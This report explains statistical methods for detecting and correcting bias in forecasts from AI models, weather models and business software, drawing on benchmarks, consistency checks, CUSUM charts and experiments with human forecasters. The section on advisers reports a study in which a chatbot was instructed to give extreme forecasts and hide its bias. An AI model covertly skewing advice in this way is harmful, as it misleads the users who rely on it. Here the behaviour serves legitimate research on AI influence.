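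Results are better on live questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on Polymarket questions and found low reliability terms (small calibration errors) for the language models. Some of the models did worse than the market mainly because they had less resolution. The low reliability terms limit how biased the models' forecasts could have been overall, but not within a single topic.

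### Parity with human experts

On standard questions, AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on questions drawn from prediction platforms and public data series. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation.

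Metaculus runs a more direct contest, FutureEval, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935). The margin was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems are less certain to match human forecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on them.

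Equal scores do not show that the AI systems are unbiased. A system whose forecasts are 8 percentage points too high on every question loses 0.0064, but slightly better resolution can offset that loss. The experts may also be biased, and a system that shares their biases can match their score.

Comparing Brier scores also takes many more questions to detect a bias than testing the mean error directly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a difference of 0.02 between an agent's Brier score and the market's takes about 350 questions, and that halving the difference quadruples the number. At that rate, detecting the 0.0064 difference that corresponds to an 8-point bias would take about 3,400 questions. A direct test of the mean error would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the same bias.

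A combined score can also hide differences between kinds of question. In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, Metaculus found that the bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points overall, but were 2.51 points behind on yes/no questions and 3.47 points ahead on numeric ones. This difference could be due to chance, since the comparison included only 63 yes/no and 21 numeric questions. An audit would still need to test the two kinds separately because errors in probabilities and errors in quantities are measured in different units.

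### Market prices as a yardstick

Auditors sometimes compare a model's probabilities with market prices, which are less noisy than outcomes of 0 and 1. But Le found calibration errors in the prices themselves, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract that pays 1 dollar if an event happens and trades at 75 cents seems to imply a 75% chance. On Kalshi, political contracts at that price paid out about 89% of the time, and weather contracts about 69%.

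A model that correctly gave political events priced at 75% a probability of 89% would look 14 points too high against the market. Prices for political contracts were too close to 50% at almost every horizon on Kalshi, and Polymarket showed the same pattern. Prices for weather contracts were too extreme in the last two days before the outcome. But many contracts depend on the same event, and Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across contract types, horizons and trade sizes is noise. An auditor should therefore not correct a price using the slope from one narrow category.

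A model may also copy the market price, as it might copy the economists' consensus, and comparing its forecast with that price would then show no bias. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that ForecastBench has tested models with access to the crowd's forecast on market questions.

Prices are more useful as a second set of forecasts to test against the same outcomes. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents with the betting market on all 104 matches. Both the agents and the market looked too cautious. Teams that the market gave about a 48% chance won 62% of the time, and those it gave about 62% won 78% of the time. If a third of the matches fell in the 48% group, the 14-point gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, so a tournament with few upsets could explain it. An auditor who tested only the agents might have concluded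 that they were biased, without seeing that the market's forecasts missed in the same direction.

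## Checking for bias before outcomes are known

Suppose a chatbot gives a 70% chance that a law passes by June and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance that it does not. The answers add up to 110%, so an auditor can tell before June that at least one of them is wrong. More generally, an auditor can run a consistency test by asking logically related questions and checking whether the answers could all be right at once.

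### Ten checks and a betting score

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten such checks. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and an event cannot be more likely than something it implies. Four checks cover combinations with "and" and "or", and three cover conditional probabilities. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of a recession at 50%, and the chance of a rate cut if there is a recession at 40%, must put the chance of both at 20%.

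To score a violation, Paleka and his colleagues treat the probabilities as betting prices and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If an event gets probability p and its negation gets q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is zero when p + q = 1. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the level at which a check counts as failed. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score about 0.057 because the formula is stricter near 0 and 1. The score doesn't show whether the sum is too high or too low, so answers of 50% and 40% also score about 0.01.

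The researchers then compared these scores with later accuracy, using forecasters built on eight language models, all since superseded. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
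| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check tracked accuracy well, but the negation check's correlation had the wrong sign on news questions. The combined score was only slightly more informative than the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. A second way of scoring violations did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures are rough because there were so few forecasters.

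Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer link between consistency and accuracy in newer models. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They then measured the guaranteed profit per unit staked that a bettor could make from inconsistencies in each model's probabilities. This profit equals the largest change that any one probability needs to make the whole set consistent. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199, or about 20 percentage points, for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

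Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

An inconsistency also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse. On resolved questions, the smallest adjustments that removed every inconsistency improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The outcomes also showed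 that the forecaster did worse on negated questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152 for the originals.

Some inconsistency is random. Averaging ten answers to each question cut the squared negation error of that system by 76%, which implies that about 85% of the error was random variation between runs. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging helped it little. Its inconsistency nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt. An auditor should therefore ask the questions separately if users will ask them that way.

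### Sixty scenarios and a signed gap

*OptimismBench*, a test published in July 2026, uses the direction of the gap to look for optimism. It has 60 invented scenarios about study, work, business, health, policy and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate request, the chance that the student does not pass, each from 0 to 100. The score for each scenario is

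Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The developers average this over the scenarios and read a positive result as optimism. By that reading, 14 of the 16 models tested are optimistic. GLM-4.7-flash scored highest, at +16.6 (95% interval +13.6 to +19.7). Only Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7 (−9.5 to −6.0), scored below zero.

As a control, the developers wrote 15 scenarios that stated the probability, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, giving a Skew of zero. The models can therefore handle complements, and the gaps appear only when they have to judge a probability for themselves. But the control does not show that a positive Skew means optimism, because that would require testing a forecaster already known to be optimistic.

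### Why Skew does not measure optimism

Removing the brackets gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping "success" and "failure" leaves this unchanged, so the score cannot distinguish optimism from pessimism. Suppose the true chance of success is 60%.

| Forecaster | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates success only | 70 | 40 | +10 |
| Inflates failure only | 60 | 50 | +10 |
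| Inflates both | 65 | 45 | +10 |
| Consistent optimist | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Consistent pessimist | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Let e₁ be the error in P(success) and e₂ the error in P(failure). The true chances add up to 100, so they cancel, and Skew = e₁ + e₂. An optimist overestimates success and underestimates failure, so a measure of optimism needs the difference between the errors:

Optimism = (e₁ − e₂) / 2

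Of the sum and difference of the two errors, only the sum can be calculated without outcomes. Suppose a model gives success and failure an average probability of 55% each, for a Skew of +10. If 40% of the ventures succeed, its errors are +15 for success and −5 for failure, and its optimism is +10. If 60% succeed, the errors are −5 for success and +15 for failure, and its optimism is −10.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) applies the same formula to the percentages that 19 models assign to pairs of words such as "likely" and "unlikely". It concludes more narrowly that the gap is a property of the pair and does not show which word's percentage is wrong, or in which direction.

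### Splitting the score around 50

*OptimismBench* also splits Skew into two parts, by subtracting 50 from the average success estimate and from the average failure estimate. The table gives the paper's figures for six models. The last column, calculated from those figures, averages P(success) with 100 − P(failure), so inflating both answers equally does not change it.

| | Success − 50 | Failure − 50 | Skew | Implied chance of success |
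|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | 47.3% |

The split shows part of the problem. The appendix attributes GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflating both answers "rather than directional optimism". Yet it describes Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 as moderately optimistic, although only their estimates of *failure* are raised. It also calls GPT-5.4 pessimistic on the exam scenario because the Skew is −8, although the model gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing.

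Using 50 as the reference point also assumes that half the ventures succeed, which nobody can check because the scenarios are invented. On that assumption, the developers conclude that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities and judges risks almost accurately. Its average answers were 43.4% for success and 48.9% for failure. But if 43.4% of such ventures succeed, its success estimates are right and its failure estimates are 7.7 points too low, which makes it too optimistic.

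The models can be compared on their implied chances of success, since all six judged the same scenarios. Sonnet 4.6, labelled a pessimist, has slightly higher implied chances than Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1, labelled optimists. The differences are small and have no published intervals, so this ranking is uncertain too, but it does not support the labels.

### Which findings survive

Models differ consistently in how far the sum of their answers to complementary questions is from 100. A model's Skew typically varied by 1.5 points across six languages, while Skew varied by 7.2 points between models tested in the same language. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, changed Skew by less than a point. The absolute level of Skew is less certain, because the developers reviewed the wording of any pair of questions whose answers missed 100 by more than 20 points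 on average.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, also changes Skew. The developers compared eleven base models with their chat versions. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. It rose by 53.5 in the one Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 in the one Mistral pair, where only 11% of the base model's answers were usable. These results show that post-training affects the sum of the answers, but they don't show that it makes models more or less optimistic. Llama-3.2-1B had the largest rise in its family, from −33.7 to +7.3. Its answers added up to about 66 before post-training and about 107 after, so the chat version was much more consistent.

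The self-debiasing test is harder to interpret. The developers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, and they concluded that the warning removed about a third of its Skew of +10. But Skew is a different quantity, and would fall by 7.2 points if the model's estimates of success and failure both fell by 3.6. If the model corrected its optimism properly, by lowering its estimate of success and raising its estimate of failure equally, Skew would not change.

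Testing the claim that most models are optimistic requires known outcomes. An auditor could choose real ventures, such as product launches or clinical trials, ask the models for the probability of success and the probability of failure before the results are known, and calculate the error in each forecast afterwards.

### Agreeing with whatever the question proposes

Acquiescence is a tendency to say "yes" to whatever is asked. In surveys of people, one estimate puts the effect at around 10%. A model that added five points to the probability of any event named in a question would have a Skew of +10, whether the event was good or bad. Half of Skew equals the lean toward "yes" that an auditor would calculate from negated questions with known outcomes.

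The design of *OptimismBench* cannot separate optimism from acquiescence, although its developers claim it does. They varied whether the scenario was about a stranger, the user or the user's friend, and found little effect. This makes flattery a less likely explanation, but a model can agree with every question without flattering anyone.

Direct evidence of acquiescence in language models is weak. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five older models legal texts and asked them to choose between neutral options, such as "Valid" and "Void". He then turned the choice into a yes/no question, which in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. When he asked whether the models *disagreed*, four of the five again favoured "no", although "no" now meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

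If a preference for "no" carried over to probabilities, it would push the sums below 100, but most models in *OptimismBench* had sums above 100. Choosing a word and estimating a probability are different tasks, however, so a model might avoid the word "yes" and still overestimate the probability of any event that a question describes.

Wording can also affect the gap. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model called Jev on items where exactly one of three labels applied. When the question described the complement of a label as "one of the other two" instead of negating the label, the average signed gap was near zero, but the typical size of the gap was similar.

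When two probabilities that should add up to 100% don't, caution and random noise are less likely explanations. If both answers are shrunk toward 50%, the errors cancel out, as they do with negated questions. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) shows that random noise in people's judgements also leaves such pairs adding up to 100% on average, but makes sums over more events too high. Shrinking can have the same effect on larger sets. If the probabilities of three exclusive options add up to 100%, moving each one 40% of the way to 50% raises their total to 120%. Jev's probabilities for its three labels added up to 114% on average, so that excess need not reflect a preference for "yes".

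An auditor could separate acquiescence from optimism by adding pairs of questions in which neither outcome is good or bad, such as whether a river's level will be above or below a given mark. If the two probabilities in each pair add up to more than 100%, and by as much as they do for success and failure, the model is probably overestimating whatever the question names.

### Asking for several estimates

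There is mixed evidence on whether asking a model for several estimates reduces bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single answer with five weighted estimates on tasks known to produce biases in people. Of 45 tests specified in advance, 11 confirmed an effect, and some of these did not concern the number of estimates. Only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. In that task, GPT-OSS-120B was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. Its answers fell short of 100% by 10.7 points more with five estimates than with one. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error shrank by 4.2 points with five estimates.

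A follow-up with four other models used problems that have a correct answer. The mean absolute error was 5.1 percentage points when the models were asked for a direct answer, 7.8 for several estimates and 10.5 for several estimates with weights. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.8 points. Applying the weights to estimates already given changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the extra error came from asking for weights.

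Jhang also tested questions with three mutually exclusive options. The mean absolute error was 8.7 points when the prompt required the probabilities to add up to 100%. It was 7.4 points when the prompt left out that requirement and the probabilities were rescaled afterwards, and 7.0 points when the model was asked about each option separately before rescaling. Neither alternative clearly improved how often the model's top choice was right.

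Rescaling probabilities to sum to 100% makes them consistent, but it can leave most of an optimistic bias in place. If a model gives success a 90% chance and failure 20%, rescaling produces 82% and 18%. If 60% of such ventures succeed, the forecast of success is still 22 points too high, down from 30.

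## Monitoring and correcting bias in a running system

Once outcomes start to arrive, the auditor of a live system has to decide after each new error whether the errors so far amount to a bias. Business software often does this with a tracking signal, the sum of the errors divided by their mean absolute error:

TS = Σ eᵢ / MAE

In the bakery, System A's errors of +4, +2, +3, −1 and +2 add up to 10 and have a mean absolute error of 2.4, so the signal is about 4.2. The customary limit is 4. Hawkes Learning's *DBS2 Textbook Student Lesson 15.4 Exercises* classifies a forecast as biased whenever the signal is above +4 or below −4, and SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, the manual for a widely used business program, gives 4.00 as the default. By that rule System A is biased after five days, although the 95% interval for its true mean error, −0.3 to +4.3, includes zero.

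### Why a fixed limit of 4 misleads

Even when forecasts are unbiased, the sum of their errors tends to move further from zero as errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, their sum after n errors has a standard deviation of σ√n. The tracking signal divides this sum by the mean absolute error, which stays near 0.8σ, so the signal's standard deviation is about 1.25√n.

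| Errors since the last reset | Standard deviation of the signal | Chance that an unbiased system is beyond ±4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | about 15% |
| 25 | 6.3 | about 50% |
| 100 | 12.5 | about 75% |

The limit is also useless for the first four errors, because the signal can never be larger than the number of errors and so cannot pass 4, however bad the forecasts are.

Resetting the sum to zero periodically keeps the signal from drifting too far. SAP's program does this when the forecasting model changes, but a model that runs unchanged for two years gets no reset. It is safer to calculate the signal over a fixed number of recent errors and choose a limit suited to that number. For 12 errors, a limit of about 8.5 gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. Hawkes Learning adds a rule that the signal should show no lasting trend, but this rule has the same weakness, because sums of unbiased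 errors often rise or fall for long stretches.

Trigg's version of the signal, from 1964, lets old errors fade instead. It keeps two running averages, one of the errors and one of their sizes:

Eₜ = βeₜ + (1 − β)Eₜ₋₁

Mₜ = β|eₜ| + (1 − β)Mₜ₋₁

The signal is Eₜ/Mₜ, which always lies between −1 and +1. With β = 0.1, a common limit is 0.51. Unbiased, independent errors put the signal beyond that limit about 5% of the time, however long the record is. In a year of daily checks, that is about 18 days, so an operator would see several false alarms. If E starts at 0 and M at 2.4, System A's five errors bring the signal to only 0.32, which is below the limit.

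### The CUSUM chart

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart ignores small errors and adds up the rest. The auditor divides each error by the standard deviation σ that errors had when the system was working well, giving z = e/σ, and keeps two sums:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

C⁺ grows when forecasts are too high, and C⁻ grows when they are too low. The chart raises an alarm when either sum passes a limit h. Subtracting k each time pulls both sums back toward zero when nothing is wrong. Auditors usually set k to half the bias they want to catch, measured in standard deviations.

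If σ is 2 loaves, System A's errors become 2, 1, 1.5, −0.5 and 1. With k = 0.5, C⁺ goes from 1.5 to 2, 3, 2 and 2.5, well short of the usual limit of 5. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives the average number of observations before an alarm:

| Bias, in standard deviations | Alarm on any single error beyond 3σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | CUSUM with a head start |
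|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

If System A's forecasts are two loaves (one standard deviation) too high, the chart should show it in about ten days. The head start sets both sums to h/2 instead of zero, which is useful for checking quickly whether a recent change to the system worked.

A false alarm every 465 days is tolerable for one product. A chain that monitors 1,000 products daily would get about two false alarms a day and would need a higher limit. These figures assume that errors are independent. If a high error tends to follow another high error, false alarms will be more frequent.

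The chart gives only a rough date for the start of a bias. In the textbook's example, the true mean rises after observation 7 and the alarm comes at observation 12. But C⁺ had been above zero since observation 2, so an auditor who dated the change from there would place it too early.

### Checking after every outcome

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm on any system. An ordinary significance test has a fixed false-alarm rate only if the auditor decides beforehand when to run it. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. If she tests then, her p-value is invalid because the data influenced when she stopped. (Testing at the 5% level on ten evenly spaced occasions raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.) If she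 waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year, and the full record may look unbiased.

Tests built on e-values let whoever monitors the system check its forecasts as often as they like. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts have no fault. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes it as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true.

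Suppose a system claims to forecast the median. A bettor starts with 1 euro and, before each outcome, stakes 40% of her money on the forecast being too high. Her money is multiplied by 1.4 if she is right and by 0.6 if she is wrong. If the forecasts really are medians, both results are equally likely, and the average multiplier is 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how often she can get rich by luck:

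P(her money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the life of the system. Nine forecasts in a row that are too high would trigger it, since 1.4⁹ is about 20.7.

The stake affects how soon the test finds a real bias. With a 40% stake, the bettor reaches 20 euros after roughly 25 forecasts if 75% of forecasts are too high. If only 60% are too high, she slowly loses money and may never detect the bias, whereas a 20% stake would get her to 20 euros after about 150 forecasts. She can adjust the stake as she learns, provided she sets it before each outcome. To look for bias in both directions, she can split the first euro between a bet on "too high" and one on "too low", and add up the winnings.

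Arnold and colleagues' method bases each bet on previous outcomes and tests the whole forecast distribution, so it can detect errors in spread as well as direction. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied the method to monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Bayesian vector autoregressions, one family of models tested, failed mainly in distinct episodes, including the financial crisis in the US and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes. However, these models were mostly overconfident, with forecast ranges that were too narrow, so an alarm from this test is not by itself evidence of directional bias. An auditor interested only in bias should bet only on direction.

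The method is much weaker for long horizons. When a model forecasts inflation a year ahead every month, the errors overlap, so Grob and colleagues split the record into 12 separate sequences of bets and average them. This raises the evidence threshold for their formal alarm from 20 to about 135. The euro-area record has at most 15 forecasts in each sequence, so a real bias could easily go unnoticed.

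### Weather models from an older climate

An alarm about a model that has performed well for years may mean that conditions have changed since it was trained. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested two AI weather models and an AI climate model on periods outside their training data. They compared the models' December to February land temperatures, excluding Antarctica and Greenland, with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the training data.

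| Model | Training years | Test years | Mean error, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 1979–2015 | 2020–2025 | −0.35 two days ahead, −0.45 nine days ahead |
| Pangu-Weather | 1979–2017 | 2020–2025 | −0.26 two days ahead, −0.07 nine days ahead |
| ACE2 (climate model) | 1940–1995, 2011–2019, 2021–2022 | 1996–2010 | −0.35 |

All three models forecast temperatures that were too low. Their forecasts most resembled temperatures from 15 to 20 years before the test period, or 20 to 30 years before it in the eastern United States. By contrast, a forecast that repeated the temperature from nine days earlier matched the current climate. Landsberg and Barnes attribute the bias to the models' forecasts shifting toward the average climate of the training data, whose midpoint was about 25 years before the test period.

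Other evidence supports this explanation. Landsberg and Barnes cite an experiment by Rackow and colleagues, who ran three AI weather models in the climates of three different years. The forecasts were generally too warm for 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for 2049, as expected if the models were pulled toward their training years. ACE2's cold bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most, even though the model takes carbon dioxide levels as an input.

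The case is less clear for Pangu-Weather. Its bias shrank almost to zero between day two and day nine, but a pull toward the training climate should, if anything, grow as the starting conditions lose influence. Both weather models also started from a US weather agency's data instead of ERA5, so differences between the two datasets may explain some of the error.

If the world keeps changing in one direction, the bias of a model that nobody updates will keep growing. A test in the model's launch year could show almost no bias. Retraining on recent data is the most direct remedy, but it can backfire if the forecasts have altered the outcomes, as a later section explains.

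### Subtracting the recent bias

An operator who cannot retrain the model can correct its output. The simplest correction subtracts the mean of the last w known errors from each new forecast:

f′ = f − (mean of the last w errors)

The bias estimate is uncertain, so correcting for it can make forecasts worse. If the true bias is δ and the errors are independent with standard deviation s, a correction based on w errors removes δ² from the mean squared error and adds s²/w. It helps only if δ is larger than s/√w, the standard error of the estimate. In the earlier example, with a bias of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a correction based on 100 errors helps slightly, but one based on 20 errors raises the mean squared error by about 0.02.

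Corrections based on longer windows react more slowly to changes in bias. If the bias grows steadily, a rolling mean of the last w errors lags (w + 1)/2 periods behind it, provided each error is known before the next forecast. With a 12-month window, forecasts whose bias grows by 1 unit a month will still have a bias of 6.5 units after correction. For forecasts made a year ahead, the latest known error comes from a forecast that is already a year old, which adds to the lag.

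Correcting forecasts for recent bias can make them worse if the bias changes sign. Suppose a model of heating demand is 3 units too high for twelve weeks, 3 too low for the next twelve, and so on through the year, and the operator subtracts the average error of the past twelve weeks from each forecast. When the forecasts first turn 3 too low, the correction still subtracts 3, making them 6 too low. By the time the correction has adapted, the bias changes sign again. The mean squared error from the bias alone rises from 9 to about 13.5, although the mean error over the year is zero with or without the correction. Comparing each season with the same season in earlier years would work better if the pattern is stable.

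A single correction also fails when groups of cases have different biases. In Landsberg and Barnes' nine-day comparison, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's temperatures were 0.91 °C too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. Adding the average shortfall of 0.45 °C to every forecast would leave the hottest tenth about 0.46 °C too cold and make the coldest tenth about 0.45 °C too warm. Pangu-Weather's coldest tenth was already 0.12 °C too warm, so warming every forecast would make that error worse. Part of this pattern may arise because any forecast of the mean leaves out some variation, as with record temperatures. Correcting each group separately works only if each group has enough recorded errors to estimate its bias.

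### Recalibrating probabilities

Subtracting a constant from probabilities can produce impossible values, such as −3%. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, avoids this. The operator fits the calibration regression described earlier to resolved questions, then uses the fitted intercept and slope to adjust each new forecast. When Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on yes/no questions is two and a half times the gain from removing a uniform bias of 8 percentage points.

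The gain might not carry over to other questions. Metaculus reports that 80% of yes/no questions resolved "no" in the second-quarter tournament, which supplied part of the data. For a bot that ignores this base rate and starts from 50%, the regression would fit an intercept of −1.39 and turn every 50% forecast into 20%. If 40% of the next set of questions resolve "yes", the raw 50% forecasts would be 10 points too high and the corrected ones 20 points too low.

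Some developers choose the correction in advance to avoid fitting it too closely to one set of questions. *AIA Forecaster* multiplies the log-odds by √3, a figure from earlier research, which moves a 70% forecast to 81%. The developers kept this factor even though 2.27 would have scored slightly better on their test questions. A fixed factor can still fail on another system. Besides the small loss of accuracy already described, multiplying by √3 increased one measure of logical inconsistency by 28% in the GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested. For example, forecasts of 50%, 25% and 25% for three exclusive options become 50%, 13% and 13%, which add up to only 76%.

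Weak evidence also suggests that pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 no longer helps newer bots. In a spring 2026 survey of bot makers, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found that bots doing this in code tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots). The result was not significant after adjusting for the 33 features tested, and the bots differed in many other ways.

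### Keeping the raw forecast

Operators should store the raw forecast, the corrected forecast and the correction, with the date each correction took effect. If the bakery subtracts two loaves from System A's forecasts and the vendor later fixes the bias in an update, the corrected forecasts will be two loaves too low, which looks like a new fault in the software. The bakery can see from the raw forecasts, whose errors now average zero, that it only needs to drop its correction.

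Without the raw forecasts, a working correction can also look unnecessary. If the manager estimates the bias from the errors of the corrected forecasts, it will be about zero, and someone may switch the correction off and bring back the original bias. Storing both versions lets the auditor compare their squared errors on the same outcomes and see whether the correction still helps. The record should also show which version the bakers saw, because that version could have influenced how much they baked.

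## Tracing AI bias in forecasts made by people

When the bakery's manager reads the software's forecast before writing down her own, a bias in her forecasts could come from the software or from her. To separate the two, an auditor has to estimate what she would have forecast without the software.

People often settle somewhere between their own first guess and the advice. If w is the weight they give the advice, the errors combine in the same proportions:

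final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × adviser's error

Suppose the manager's own forecasts would average 6 loaves too low, the software's average 4 too high, and w is 0.5. Her final forecasts then average 1 loaf too low. The biased software raised her forecasts by 5 loaves but left them less biased. If her own forecasts had averaged 2 loaves too high, the same software would have left her 3 too high. So the auditor needs to know both how far the advice moved people and where they started.

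### Assigning the adviser at random

The most reliable method is to randomly assign forecasters to work with or without the AI adviser. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in whether they had the adviser, so a clear difference in their mean errors is the adviser's effect. If both groups answer the same questions, the outcomes cancel out when the auditor subtracts one mean error from the other, so the auditor can measure the effect before any question resolves. The auditor still needs the outcomes to tell whether the adviser increased the bias.

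Random assignment measures the effect of offering one particular adviser to particular people, including those who ignore it, so it does not show how much the advice changed the forecasts of those who used it. If people who were not offered the adviser consult a chatbot on their phones, the measured effect will also be too small.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with 991 participants. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model that was given instructions for good forecasting. Another could consult the same model, but instructed to ignore base rates, take extreme positions and hide its bias. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts. The table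 shows the average size of participants' errors, in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately flawed | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both GPT-4 Turbo groups were more accurate than the control group, and over all six questions the flawed assistant helped about as much as the good one. The flawed assistant did this well because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants answered far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of Bitcoin. The median forecast in the flawed group was about 100,000 times higher, and the group's errors were smaller. As with the bakery's manager, an adviser that leaned high may have helped people whose forecasts would otherwise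 have been too low.

Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment could have tested directly whether bias passes from an assistant to its users. When the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts, the flawed assistant's were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%, and the good assistant's were too low on five. But the researchers scored participants only on absolute error, so the direction of the users' errors is unknown.

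The control group also had an AI assistant, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without one. The researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or did not use their assistant. If different kinds of people avoided each of the three assistants, the remaining groups are not fully comparable.

In a later experiment, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, randomly assigned them to consult ChatGPT or talk to peers, and then asked them to forecast again. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the peer group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. The ChatGPT group became less accurate and the peer group more accurate.

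This is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT led to higher forecasts than talking to peers, but weak evidence that ChatGPT makes forecasts too high in general, because all the forecasts concerned one stock in one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the same optimistic forecasts would have seemed skillful. The study also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so part of the $7.31 gap could be because talking to peers made people more cautious.

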